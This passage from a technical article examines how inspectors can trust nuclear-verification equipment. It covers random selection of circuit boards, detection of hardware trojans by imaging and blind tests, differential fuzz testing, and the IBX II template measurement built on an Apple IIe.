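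6. The parties test the chosen board together and use it for the inspection.

The last two steps follow a 2012 proposal by MacArthur and colleagues. Normally, each party wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private. Under this proposal, the host gets the last private look but does not know which copy the inspector will choose. The inspector examines other copies, which have never held secret data, at home for as long as necessary.

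The parties also have to decide whether to draw single chips, boards or whole instruments. Geelhood and colleagues would use sockets for the chips that the inspector may draw and solder down the rest. In *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues recommend small modules because they are cheaper to duplicate and easier to ship. Their example is a neutron detector made of six separate slabs. They warn against very small items, which are easy to lose track of.

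They also argue that size is now a bigger concern than complexity, since an inspector who can take a small module home has time to examine even a complicated one. This is reasonable for a board with a few dozen chips. It is less convincing for a modern processor, because no laboratory can examine one completely, even though it is small enough to post.

### What a random draw achieves

Certification gives the host time alone with every board, and the draw limits what the host can do with that time. Suppose there are *N* = 20 boards and the host has altered *m* of them. The inspector draws one for use and dismantles *k* = 5 of the others. If dismantling always reveals a change, the host succeeds only when the board in use is altered and all five dismantled boards are clean:

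P(success) = (*m*/*N*) × C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N* − 1, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The first factor is the chance that the inspector picks an altered board for use. The second is the chance that all five dismantled boards come from the 20 − *m* clean ones.

| Altered boards | Host succeeds | Inspector finds an altered board |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 25.0% |
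| 2 | 7.4% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 8.0% | 60.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The host does best with three altered boards, which give it an 8% chance of success and a 60% chance of getting caught. In the remaining cases, the inspector finds nothing but is using a clean board. Few governments would accept those odds if discovery would end the treaty.

Dismantling more of the 20 boards helps only up to a point, because if the host alters just one, there is always a 1 in 20 chance that the inspector will pick it for use. A larger pool helps more, because with 40 boards and ten dismantled, the host's best chance falls to about 4%.

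These figures depend on the inspector recognizing an altered board. If each dismantled altered board has only a probability *d* of revealing the change, the host can afford to alter more of them:

| Chance of recognizing an altered board (*d*) | Best number to alter | Host succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 8% |
| 50% | 6 | 14% |
| 20% | 16 | 34% |
| 10% | 20 | 59% |
| 0% | 20 | 100% |

This table is still optimistic, because it treats each dismantled board as an independent chance to notice the change. A laboratory that cannot see an alteration in one board will probably miss it in the next four. If there is a 50% chance that the laboratory's methods can reveal the alteration at all, the host does best to alter all 20 boards and will succeed half the time.

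Comparing twenty boards with one another can't reveal an alteration they all share, so the inspector needs an independently bought chip for comparison. Random selection and anonymous purchase therefore depend on each other.

Buying from several sellers reduces the risk from a supplier that rigs its chips. If four sellers each provide the chips for five boards, and one seller's chips are all rigged in a way no laboratory can detect, the chance that the instrument contains a rigged chip is 25%. If that seller had supplied the chips for all the boards, the chance would be 100%. But if all four sellers get their stock from the same factory, buying from several sellers does not protect against sabotage at that factory.

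The arithmetic also stops applying once the draw is over. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues write that random selection, which people often view as a panacea, only moves the examination to another time and place. The inspector must be sure that nobody has since changed the board in use or the boards on their way home. This is especially difficult when the instrument is large and stands in the host's facility far from the border. In their 2012 paper, MacArthur and colleagues add that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that its practicalities, though it is often proposed, are poorly understood.

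### Three cases of compromised equipment

Documents that Edward Snowden took from the US National Security Agency, published in 2014, describe how the agency intercepted network equipment on its way to selected customers, added surveillance devices and sent it on. To do this, the agency had to know which parcel was going to which customer. A buyer who paid in a shop and carried the equipment away would have given the agency no parcel to intercept, but would still be at risk if the agency had followed them to the shop or could reach the equipment later.

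Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to governments. In 2020 the *Washington Post* reported that American and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company for years and had it sell weakened machines to many customers and secure ones to a few friendly governments. This required knowing who each customer was, and customers could hardly buy anonymously because only governments and similar bodies bought such machines. The machines also had no mass market, so they would have failed the third of Geelhood and colleagues' conditions. A customer able to compare a weakened machine with a secure one might have noticed the difference.

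Counterfeiters, by contrast, do not need to know the buyer. *The Fake Cisco* (Janushkevich, 2020) describes network switches that an IT company bought without realizing they were counterfeit. They worked normally until a software upgrade in 2019 disabled them. The security firm F-Secure compared two of them with a genuine switch from an authorized distributor. One had an extra component on its circuit board, and on the other somebody had removed the markings from two chips.

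Janushkevich concluded with reasonable confidence that the counterfeits contained no backdoor. The counterfeiters probably wanted only to make money, but they had bypassed the checks that should have stopped unauthorized hardware from working. One switch stored software identical to Cisco's official version and most likely changed it after loading it into memory, so a byte-for-byte comparison of the stored file would not have revealed the change.

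Buying anonymously would not have protected this company, and it could make counterfeits more likely. Authorized distributors keep records of their customers, and a manufacturer can confirm that a unit is genuine only if the buyer asks. A buyer who avoids both to stay anonymous may end up with a dealer whose stock has no known history. The parties could instead have an ordinary electronics company that regularly orders such parts buy them from authorized distributors, but they would have to trust that company to keep quiet.

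The investigation also shows why a reference unit is useful. The port numbers on the counterfeit switch were the wrong shade of white, but this was hard to notice without a genuine switch next to it.

### Revisions, shortages and conspicuous orders

Manufacturers change their products for ordinary reasons, and an inspector can easily mistake such a change for sabotage. F-Secure's genuine switch was a later hardware version than the counterfeits and had a different model of memory chip. Janushkevich could not tell whether the difference in memory chips was a sign of forgery, because there was no genuine switch of the same version as the counterfeits to compare. Huang writes in the bunniestudios essay on trustable hardware that chips are surprisingly malleable even after the design has gone to the factory, and recalls suppliers replacing parts without telling the customer.

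Lot numbers help the parties recognize such differences. Chips from the same production lot should match closely, so an unexplained difference between them is more suspicious than one between chips made five years apart. This is a reason to buy from a single lot, but buying from several sellers usually produces several lots. If the 20 boards contain chips from four lots, with five boards per lot, there is a 26% chance that none of the five dismantled boards comes from the same lot as the board in use. The inspector can avoid this by dismantling at least one board from each lot.

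A manufacturer may stop making the part while the treaty is still in force, as happened with the neutron counters Sandia designed in the 1980s. Geelhood and colleagues therefore wanted the parties to buy enough spares at the start for the instrument's expected life, and warned that random selection would use up many of them. For example, the parties might make a new draw before each of ten inspections and dismantle five boards each time, and the host might destroy the one board used in each inspection because it has held secret data. They would then need 74 boards at the start to have 20 left for the last draw.

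An order for 74 of every chip on a parts list is conspicuous, especially if the list is already public. Smaller orders over several months attract less attention, as do odd quantities and extra parts that the instrument doesn't need. But splitting the order brings in parts from more production lots, and the longer buying period delays publication of the design.

Small buyers can also have trouble getting popular parts. Huang's oscillator cost about $0.64 in quantities of 10,000, and a million of them would fit on about 18 silicon wafers, so the factory could make plenty. But a phone manufacturer buying the same part would be a far more important customer than someone buying a few dozen.

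Export controls can make it impossible to buy parts anonymously. Geelhood and colleagues advised designers of the monitoring system for the Mayak store to consider these controls when choosing computers, and if necessary to use less powerful ones or arrange an exemption. A request for an exemption would normally have to name the buyer, the destination and the use. The group also thought the source code of ROM-DOS was likely to be subject to export controls because its owner sold it as intellectual property, while freely downloadable operating systems probably were not. A simple processor that both parties can buy in their own countries avoids the problem and gives each side an independent source of chips for comparison.

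## Checking the delivered parts and the assembled instrument

Random selection works only if the inspector's laboratory can recognize an altered part. The parties start with inexpensive checks that leave the part usable, because they can apply these to every unit, including the one that will make the measurement. The laboratory does the destructive checks last, on units that the inspector draws by lot and takes home.

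| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses | Can the unit still be used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of both sides of the board | Extra, missing or relabelled parts, changed conductors | Everything inside the packages | Yes |
| Electrical tests | Broken or wrong parts, large additions to a chip | Small additions, functions that stay off during the test | Yes |
| Ordinary X-ray | Buried conductors, wiring between a chip and its pins, a second chip in the package | Transistors | Usually, though a high dose can damage stored data |
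| Infrared imaging through the back of the chip | Circuit blocks and, in older chips, single logic gates | Upper layers of wiring, fine detail in modern chips | Yes |
| Removal of layers and electron microscopy | Single logic cells and wires | Very faint differences | No |

### Photographs, electrical tests and X-rays

Software can line up a photograph of a board with one of the golden copy and mark the differences, so a person has to examine only a few places. An extra component, like the one on the counterfeit Cisco switch, is easy to find this way. Chips are harder to judge. According to bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, the standard check for a genuine chip is still to look at its printed markings and package finish. Counterfeiters often make mistakes in the font, the mark next to pin 1 or the composition of the plastic, but a government can afford to reproduce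 these details correctly.

Most modern microcontrollers also have an electronic serial number, but buyers usually have no easy way to check it with the manufacturer, and asking would end the parties' anonymity.

Electrical testing begins by checking that each chip does its documented job. A more sensitive test compares the chip's power consumption and other electrical signals with those of a golden copy, because added transistors draw a little current even when idle. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) puts the limit of such comparisons at additions 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the original circuit. In a 6502, which has 4,237 transistors, the test would then detect an addition of about four transistors, or even one. In AMD's Opteron of 2003, which has 100 million, an addition of 10,000 transistors might go unnoticed,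 which is more than two 6502s contain. These ratios assume that genuine chips are nearly identical, but old 6502s from different factories may differ from one another by more than a small switch would add.

Most modern chips have a built-in test circuit called a scan chain, which connects their registers in a long line. A tester feeds in a pattern of ones and zeros, lets the logic run, and reads out the results. Manufacturers use this to find production defects, but they keep the patterns secret and often disable the chain permanently before selling the chip.

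Even with access to the chain, an inspector could miss a trojan. The chip has to enter a test mode, and the trojan could respond by giving the tester results from an unaltered copy of the circuit. But the copy takes up space on the silicon, so an image might show it.

Ordinary X-ray machines cannot resolve transistors, but X-ray ptychography can show much finer detail. As *Nothing can hide from ptychographic X ray laminography* (2022) explains, X-rays strike a rotating sample in overlapping spots about two micrometres wide. The chip's copper wiring scatters them, and a computer reconstructs a three-dimensional image from the scattering patterns. Researchers have used ptychography to check part of the wiring of a 16-nanometre chip against its design. But only a handful of physics laboratories have a suitable X-ray source, and according to bunniestudios, imaging 20 cubic micrometres takes about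 three hours.

### Infrared light through the back of the chip

Silicon is opaque to visible light but transparent to infrared light with a wavelength of about 1,000 nanometres or more. Huang (2023) used this property to develop an inspection method called IRIS. A lamp shines light with a wavelength of about 1,050 nanometres through the back of the chip, and a slightly modified digital camera records the light reflected by the circuit. The chip can stay on its circuit board and works normally afterwards.

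Huang's automated machine takes seconds to image each square millimetre of a chip. Most users would have a cheaper, less convenient setup and compare their pictures with reference images from machines like this one. Huang would like such equipment to cost hundreds or perhaps thousands of dollars, so that many people inspect their chips and attackers run a real risk of exposure. Widespread inspection would also help anonymous buyers who rely on other customers to notice altered chips.

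The wavelength limits the detail in the image to about a micrometre. At that resolution, an inspector has a reasonable chance of counting all the logic gates in a chip made with a 130-nanometre process. At 22 nanometres, a gate may be only a few pixels wide, but the inspector can still use the image to rule out more than a couple of dozen undeclared flip-flops. This is a tight limit for a chip with hundreds of thousands of gates, but it doesn't exclude a hidden switch, because 24 flip-flops can store a 24-bit trigger with about 16.8 million possible values.

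Huang therefore combines the image with a scan chain, which checks the wiring between small groups of gates. The image limits how much extra logic a trojan could use to fake the results. For a 22-nanometre chip, Huang suggests dividing the chain into several segments and sending each one patterns that cannot be predicted from the others. A trojan would then need more logic to give the right answers, ideally more than the image allows. Huang has not yet proved how much logic a trojan would need, so the method gives a high probability rather than a guarantee.

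A few extra kilobytes of memory would not noticeably change the size or power consumption of a chip like the Baochip-1x, and a circuit could keep them inaccessible until it received a secret sequence. But memory is easier to limit than logic, because memory cells need address decoders and amplifiers around them that are large enough to see. In bunniestudios' image of a block of 1,024 32-bit words, there are 16 column circuits on each side of a central strip, which confirms the 32-bit width.

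The rows are too fine to see. One extra row in this block would hold four words, or 16 bytes. If the attacker had to use the factory's standard memory designs, the extra row would require another level of address decoding and visibly change the block's size. An attacker who could redesign the block inside the factory might hide the row, though Huang thinks an infrared image would probably reveal it even at 22 nanometres.

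IRIS shows little of a chip's upper wiring, so it could miss a change that only reroutes existing gates. It also needs the back of the chip to be exposed and preferably polished, but many ordinary packages cover it. It doesn't work on chips with power wiring on the back, which some of the most advanced processors have.

### An 8-micrometre chip and a modern one

The 6502's features are about eight times as wide as the smallest detail that IRIS can show. In an ordinary microscope image with pixels 1.5 micrometres wide, the whole chip covers about seven million pixels, fewer than a phone camera records. Someone first has to open the package, usually with acid, but a careful laboratory can often keep the chip working. The inspector could then image the same chip that goes into the instrument, and would easily notice a forgery made with a much finer process.

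Imaging a 14-nanometre chip may require pixels one nanometre wide. One layer of a chip measuring 10 by 10 millimetres would then take 10^14 pixels, or 100 terabytes at one byte per pixel. An electron microscope that spent two microseconds on each pixel would need more than six years for that layer, and the chip has many layers. Microscopes with several beams are faster, but the laboratory still has to remove each layer evenly before it can image the next.

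The number of transistors also determines whether a person can examine the images. At ten seconds per transistor, a person would need about 12 hours for a 6502 and nearly 32 years for an Opteron. For the Opteron, the inspector has to leave the comparison to software and find out how many changes it misses.

### Blind tests with four generations of chips

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues in Germany and Belgium measured this in a blind test, comparing four chips with their design files. The chips came from 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes and contained 3.4 million standard cells in total. A standard cell is a ready-made piece of layout that performs a simple logical operation or, if it is a filler cell, fills a gap.

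Moos had designed the chips and had them made before the test. Since nobody could add trojans to finished chips, Moos altered the design files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. Each file then differed from its chip in ten random places. In four of them, the chip had a logic cell where the file showed a filler, as if somebody had added the cell. In the other six, the chip and the file had different logic cells. The examiners did not know where the changes were.

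They milled and etched away the silicon from the back until they reached the lowest layer, which contains the cells. Then they took several thousand electron microscope images, joined them, and cropped out the image of each cell at the position given in the design file. To find added cells, the software looked for vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots in a logic cell. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with a reference image of the type named in the file.

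| Process | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging and analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 36 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 26 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 58 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 40 hours |

The examiners found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. They also raised 517 false alarms, a tiny share of the cells but 14 times the number of real changes found, so somebody has to look at each suspicious cell again. Some alarms came from dirt, and on the smallest chip a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells.

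These results are good for anyone who has the design file and can spare the chip. The test covered only the lowest layer, so it did not show whether the team would have noticed a change in the wiring above. If each replaced cell on the 28-nanometre chip had an independent 50% chance of detection, a switch that required ten replaced cells would go entirely undetected only about once in 1,000 attempts. But the changes in the test were random, and an attacker would choose the replacements more carefully. Some alterations also leave the visible layout unchanged.

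The misses could have been due to poor images or to cells that look too similar. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, tested this with the published images. They built a model of each cell type from 50 examples, keeping only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed most of the dirt and noise. Then they compared pairs of models. If two cells have 16 vias between them and 12 match in position, the pair scores 12/16, or 0.75. Different cells of equal width scored 0.50 on average in the 28-nanometre process and between 0.35 and 0.37 in the other three. Cells in the smallest process therefore look more alike, even with most of the noise removed.

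The models also improved detection. The earlier software raised an alarm if a cell fitted its declared type poorly, which a speck of dust can cause. The new software raises one only if another type fits better. It found every change in the original test and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. It raised more on the 65-nanometre chip because it mistook bright specks for vias. Dorschel and colleagues used data that were already public, so this was not a second blind test.

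They recommend identifying cells that look alike before designing a chip and leaving them out, which should make the chip only slightly larger or slower. The parties could require this for an ASIC of their own. They cannot choose the cells in a commercial chip and seldom have its design file, so they can only compare it with other chips of the same model.

### Combining the checks

In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) recommend several layers of protection because no single technique is sufficient, with the most effort going to the chips whose failure would do the most harm. Cankaya and colleagues, who cite this survey, add that an update cannot repair a compromised chip once it is in use.

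Ilhan and colleagues also propose neutral verification authorities and ways for manufacturers to share data without revealing trade secrets. In an inspection instrument, the most important chips to examine are the processor, the program memory and the chip that drives the pass light. At 40 hours per chip, the average in the blind test, examining all 12 chips on each of five boards would take 100 days of laboratory time, while examining only these three on each board would take 25 days.

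A laboratory can combine these checks by taking an infrared image of a chip before removing its layers. If the electron microscope then shows that the chip is unaltered, the image can serve as a reference for the instrument's own chip, which has to stay intact. The inspector still depends on the random draw to guard against alterations too small to see in infrared.

### Reference sources and golden copies

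An instrument made from good parts can still give wrong results if somebody has connected or calibrated them wrongly. Geelhood and colleagues therefore include tests of the finished instrument with unclassified radioactive sources of known composition. If the instrument shows only pass or fail, the inspector needs sources that should fail as well as sources that should pass. Suppose the inspector tosses a coin before each of ten tests to decide which kind to use. A fake instrument consisting of a battery and a green LED that is always lit would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving ten correct results. Sources just above and below the threshold also show whether the instrument is accurate near the point where pass changes to fail. These tests would not reveal a hidden switch if the host left it off during testing.

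The inspector looks for tampering by comparing the instrument with the golden copy. Stored data, such as the program, can be compared exactly. Physical parts never match exactly, so the parties have to agree beforehand which differences are acceptable in a photograph, a supply current or the shape of a pulse. If they set the limits after the measurement, the host can explain away any difference as normal variation.

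The inspector cannot be sure that a chip used as a golden copy is clean until a laboratory has taken it apart. After that, only the chip's images and earlier measurements can serve as the reference.

Geelhood and colleagues want the inspector to check the instrument's state before each use. They also want a long private examination of the instrument or a duplicate beforehand, so that the inspector knows what to look for when both parties are in the room.

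### Differential fuzz testing

Comparing individual items can miss a change in an item that nobody thought to compare. In tests by Vavrek and colleagues, the hidden code replaced functions in a widely used numerical library while the measurement program was running. The program's source code stayed the same, so its hash would still have matched the golden copy. Their method, differential fuzz testing, runs the instrument with the same random settings before and after the host has it, to look for the effects of such changes. A single test covers the detector, electronics, libraries and program.

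The test instrument had a cubic sodium iodide crystal, about ten centimetres on each side, which gives off light when gamma rays strike it. A photomultiplier turned the light into electrical pulses, and a small Linux computer recorded them in 1,024 energy channels. Each measurement of the caesium source lasted 30 seconds. The random settings included the gain, which changes the height of the pulses, and the pulse width.

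Radioactive decay is random, so two spectra differ even if nobody has touched the instrument. Vavrek and colleagues measure the difference with

*D* = (1/1024) × Σ (*a*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ)² / (*a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ)

Here *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ are the counts in channel *j* before and after the host had the instrument. Chance alone gives a value of about 1. A channel that rises from 1,000 counts to 1,100 contributes 100² / 2,100 ≈ 4.8, which is well above 1. A rise from 100 to 110 is also 10%, but it contributes only about 0.5 and can't be distinguished from chance. Detecting a 1% change as easily as a 10% change takes about 100 times as many counts. With the same source, each measurement would last 50 minutes instead of 30 seconds, and a sequence of 100 would take three and a half days.

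In the first test, the hidden code depended on the time of day. In the second, it reacted to the radiation itself. It compared the total count with the count expected from a genuine item, then added or removed gamma rays to reduce the difference. The random settings also changed the total, so the caesium source was enough to activate the code, and 70 of the 100 comparisons crossed the threshold.

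The second test also produced a false alarm. Vavrek and colleagues had to raise the threshold from 2 to 4, probably because the photomultiplier's gain had drifted. Even so, the first comparison on the untampered instrument exceeded the new threshold, perhaps because the detector had just started up. Under their rule that one high value raises an alarm, the inspector would have accused an honest host. A rule that required several high values would easily have distinguished one high value from 70. This matters more in longer sequences. If each comparison has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 100 comparisons have a 9.5% chance of at least one.

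Temperature is likely to cause more trouble in a real inspection. Vavrek and colleagues ran both sequences in the same place within a few hours, while an inspector might have to compare measurements made weeks apart in two countries. They suggest detectors that are less sensitive to temperature, such as cadmium zinc telluride. A circuit that keeps the gain stable would also help, but the inspector would have to check its parts too.

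The method needs a first sequence from an untampered instrument, so it suits equipment that the inspector supplies. If the host supplies the instrument, the inspector would have to use a verified duplicate as the reference, but two detectors never respond in exactly the same way.

The timing of the second sequence matters too. Hidden code could delete itself after falsifying the measurement, so Vavrek and colleagues suggest testing before the measurement as well, if the treaty allows it. The host must also have no chance to remove the code before returning the instrument.

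They would also like to record the computer's processing time and workload. Code that duplicates gamma-ray records may have to rearrange the recorded times so that the intervals still look random, and the extra computing could reveal the code.

Information barriers suit this method poorly because they output only a few bits and because instruments such as TRIS have few or no settings that a user can easily change. This restriction is itself a security measure. The parties could instead test the detector and its analyser before connecting them to the barrier, and check the barrier's much smaller circuit by other means.

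## Worked example: a warhead measurement on a 1 MHz processor

Kütt and Glaser built IBX II to find out whether a processor from the 1970s could do everything a template measurement requires. Their Apple IIe has eight expansion slots, and they designed cards for two of them. One card supplies the detector with high voltage, and the other turns the detector's pulses into numbers. The computer's 6502 processor builds the spectrum, calibrates it and compares it with the template.

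### From gamma ray to channel number

Suppose a gamma ray of 662 keV, the energy typical of caesium-137, loses all its energy in the detector's sodium iodide crystal. The crystal gives off about 38,000 photons of light per MeV, so this gamma ray produces about 25,000. Some of these photons release electrons from a light-sensitive surface in the photomultiplier, which multiplies each electron into roughly ten million. This produces a brief electrical pulse whose size depends on the gamma ray's energy.

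In their 2017 talk, Kütt and Glaser described how the converter card processes the pulse. A preamplifier turns the pulse's charge into a voltage, a second amplifier sets its height, and a series of filters broadens and smooths it. A peak-hold circuit then holds the highest voltage while the converter measures it. A gamma ray of 3,000 keV gives about 10 volts, so the one from caesium gives about 2.2 volts.

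The converter divides its range into 4,096 steps. If the range is ten volts, 2.2 volts corresponds to about step 900. The processor reads only the top eight of the converter's twelve bits. This is the same as dividing by 16 and dropping the remainder, so it gets 56. It adds one to the count in channel 56, then reads the card again to reset it for the next pulse.

The spectrum has 256 channels, each about 12 keV wide. Each channel's count is stored in two bytes, so it can go up to 65,535, and the whole spectrum takes up 512 bytes. The measurement stops after 262,144 events, so a channel would overflow only if at least a quarter of them landed in it.

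### What the slow processor costs

Kütt and Glaser acknowledged in 2018 that using old hardware reduces performance. Detecting a pulse, converting it and storing the result takes about 50 microseconds, during which the card cannot register another gamma ray. The converter accounts for only 10 to 15 of those microseconds. The 6502 runs 50 clock cycles in 50 microseconds, and even its fastest instructions take two, so the data-collection code has to be very short.

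At 50 microseconds per event, the instrument could never record more than 20,000 events a second. The practical limit is much lower because gamma rays arrive at random and start to overlap. If they arrive at an average rate *r*, the probability that at least one more arrives within a time *t* is

*p* = 1 − e^(−*rt*)

At 20,000 events a second, *rt* is 1 and 63% of events would overlap with another. At 2,000 a second, which Kütt and Glaser consider typical for a treaty measurement from one metre away, *rt* is 0.1 and 9.5% would overlap. Some of the overlapping gamma rays are lost, while others add to a pulse that is still rising and make it look more energetic. The same errors occur when the instrument records the template, so they largely cancel out if the two rates are similar.

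If the instrument records 2,000 events a second, it collects 262,144 in 131 seconds. If instead 2,000 gamma rays reach the detector each second, the instrument misses about one in eleven and needs 144 seconds. The statistical comparison would work with far fewer events, but Kütt and Glaser collect this many because the program has to locate a small calibration peak, which averaged about 130 counts in its central channel.

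### Calibrating with welding rods

A photomultiplier's gain drifts with temperature and voltage, so gamma rays of the same energy may land in channel 56 one day and channel 55 the next. To correct for this, Kütt and Glaser placed twelve short pieces of thorium-bearing welding rod around the crystal. One of thorium's decay products, thallium-208, emits gamma rays of 2,614.5 keV, near the top of the spectrum.

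The program finds this peak by moving a fixed-width window until the average channel of the counts inside it matches the window's centre. It then rescales the spectrum to put the peak in channel 226. If it finds the peak in channel 220, for example, it multiplies every channel number by 226/220, so the counts in channel 110 move to channel 113. The 6502 does this with whole-number multiplication and division. A lookup table, which the builders make when they first test the instrument, corrects for the detector's uneven response at different energies. The calibration doesn't have to be exact, as long as it is the same for the template and the inspected item.

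Finally, the program merges the channels into twelve bins. A follow-up paper, *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020), uses bins 250 keV wide, or about 21 channels each. IBX II ignores gamma rays below 150 keV because a container, or a host that wants to influence the result, can easily block them.

### Comparing twelve numbers with the template

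The comparison is a chi-squared test:

χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ

Here *M*ᵢ is the number of counts measured in bin *i*, *T*ᵢ is the number in the template, and the sum runs over all twelve bins. Dividing by *T*ᵢ accounts for random variation, which is typically about 100 counts in a bin of 10,000 and about 10 in a bin of 100. Either variation adds about 1 to the total.

Barak, Glaser and colleagues (2018), in *Punched-Out!!*, published the twelve numbers for a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball. Suppose an inspected item gives the same numbers, except that 1,000 counts have moved from the first bin to the third:

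| Bin | Energy (keV) | Template | Inspected item | Contribution to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–250 | 110,029 | 109,029 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 250–500 | 88,437 | 88,437 | 0 |
| 3 | 500–750 | 28,206 | 29,206 | 35.5 |
| 4–12 | 750–3,000 | 35,472 | 35,472 | 0 |
| Total | | 262,144 | 262,144 | 44.5 |

Only 0.4% of the counts have moved, but a genuine item would rarely score so high. A genuine item's χ² averages about 11, because the total is fixed and only eleven of the twelve numbers can vary independently. Glaser and colleagues put the chance of it exceeding 30 at about 0.1%. The test is much more sensitive to changes in bins with few counts. If the 1,000 counts had moved to the twelfth bin, which has only 333 in the template, χ² would be over 3,000.

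The parties have to negotiate the pass/fail threshold. Even identical warheads would occasionally fail at a threshold of 30, so the parties would need a rule for repeating the measurement. Real warheads of the same type also differ in age and manufacture, which calls for a higher threshold. But a higher threshold makes cheating easier, and the item in the table would pass at a threshold of 100.

### Results with cobalt and caesium

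Kütt and Glaser tested the instrument with small laboratory sources. Two cobalt-60 sources, 35 millimetres from the crystal, served as the valid item. For the invalid item, they added a caesium-137 source 140 millimetres away, which produced a small extra peak at 662 keV. They averaged 150 measurements of the valid item to make the template.

They then plotted χ² for 150 measurements of each item. The two groups were clearly separate, with an arbitrarily chosen threshold of 100 falling between them. An earlier test with 30 measurements of each item, presented in their 2017 talk, had also separated the two.

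The paper mentions 450 measurements in all, and 150 of them appear to belong to a different experiment. The 150 measurements of the valid item are therefore probably the same ones that went into the template. This reuse hardly lowers χ², because each measurement makes up less than 1% of the average. But the comparison doesn't show how well a valid item would match a template recorded weeks earlier, in a different room and with the detector in a slightly different position.

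In the other experiment, Kütt and Glaser compared IBX II with the Osprey, a modern commercial detector system. They placed sodium-22 and caesium-137 sources in front of each instrument and averaged 150 measurements. After they condensed the Osprey's 4,096 channels to 256, the spectra were practically the same. IBX II's resolution, the width of a peak at half its height, was 6.8% at 662 keV, or about 45 keV. The sodium iodide crystal limits the resolution, so a faster computer would not have narrowed the peaks.

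### The earlier instrument on a Red Pitaya board

The first Princeton instrument, IBX, used the same model of detector and processed its pulses mostly digitally. The photomultiplier connected almost directly to the fast converter on the Red Pitaya board, with a resistor to help the pulse die away. For each pulse the FPGA picked out, the software added 384 voltage readings to calculate the energy, so the instrument needed no preamplifier, filters or peak-hold circuit.

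It could also detect many overlapping pulses, which IBX II cannot. Kütt and colleagues compared each pulse's total with its greatest depth (the pulses were negative) and discarded pulses with an unusual ratio between the two.

| | IBX | IBX II |
|---|---|---|
| Time in which a second pulse can interfere | 3 µs | 50 µs |
| Events affected at 2,000 a second | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Highest count rate | About 3,000 a second | 20,000 a second in theory |
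| Resolution at 662 keV | 6.0% | 6.8% |
| Values in the template | 2,500 | 12 |
| Test measurement | 1 minute, about 175,000 events | 2–3 minutes, 262,144 events |
| Software | Linux, C++ and Python | About 4,000 bytes of machine code |

IBX's processor had a clock rate 866 times as high as IBX II's, but the instrument recorded only about 3,000 events a second because it saved data from each pulse on a memory card. Better software could probably have raised this limit. Even so, IBX II's slow processor is only a small disadvantage at the rates that Kütt and Glaser expect in an inspection.

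IBX also distinguished the valid item from the invalid one. Kütt and colleagues made 50 one-minute measurements with the caesium source, which added about 7% to the count rate, and 50 without it. The largest gap between the running totals of the spectrum and the template averaged 0.004 for the valid item and 0.016 for the invalid one, with a spread of 0.003 for both. They set the threshold at 0.010.

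Which instrument is simpler depends on what one counts. *Information barrier experimental*, the 2018 journal article on IBX, presents the small number of components between crystal and spectrum as an advantage. IBX II has many more visible parts, including a complete home computer and the amplifiers, filters and logic chips on the added cards, so IBX would be simpler to assemble or repair.

IBX II is simpler than IBX when judged by the functions an inspector has to account for. The inspector can use an oscilloscope to follow the pulse through each stage of its converter card, and one person can read the whole program. In IBX, the pulse goes into a closed chip that also runs Linux, stores the template and switches on the result light. Hackaday (2018) reported from the talk in Leipzig that Kütt and Glaser themselves considered IBX too complex to verify. Kütt and colleagues had already called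 the partly closed Red Pitaya an interim solution.

IBX II still has more functions than the measurement needs. Its demonstration mode displays the spectrum and the exact χ² on a monitor, which would reveal secrets in a real inspection. According to ohnemax (2017), in *IBX[ 12-Bit Rev. 1*]], the converter card has eight lights that the program can switch by writing to one memory address. A pass/fail result needs only one or two. The high-voltage card contains a closed commercial module, and a change in its voltage would change the height of every pulse. The thorium calibration would correct a steady change, but not one that came and went during the measurement.

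### What a coarse spectrum misses

IBX II cannot determine the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. The two gamma-ray peaks that Karpius and Williams used for this are 4 keV apart, and the sodium iodide crystal blurs each over about 45 keV. A germanium detector could separate them, but it needs cryogenic cooling and is hard to operate in the field. It also records the detailed spectrum that the host most wants to protect. A template instrument avoids this problem because it only has to check whether two items look alike, without identifying any isotope.

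Plutonium absorbs most of the gamma rays from its interior, so the detector mainly receives those from near the surface. Göttsche and Glaser point out in *Designing a Template Information Barrier Based on Low-resolution Gamma Spectroscopy* that standard gamma spectrometry can confirm only that the item's surface matches the template. A host could hollow out a plutonium component, keep the removed material, and present the shell as the complete item.

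Göttsche, Schirm and Glaser (2016), in *Low-resolution gamma-ray spectrometry for an information barrier*, propose two additional checks. One compares the total count rate, which depends on how large the item looks from the detector. The other uses a sheet of polyethylene in front of the detector. Neutrons from fission throughout the plutonium reach the sheet, where hydrogen captures some of them and emits gamma rays of 2,223 keV. The resulting peak grows with the mass of fissile material. In simulations of plutonium objects, the three checks together distinguished valid items from a variety of invalid ones. The 2,223 keV peak would fall in the ninth of the twelve bins, so IBX II could in principle include it in its χ² test.

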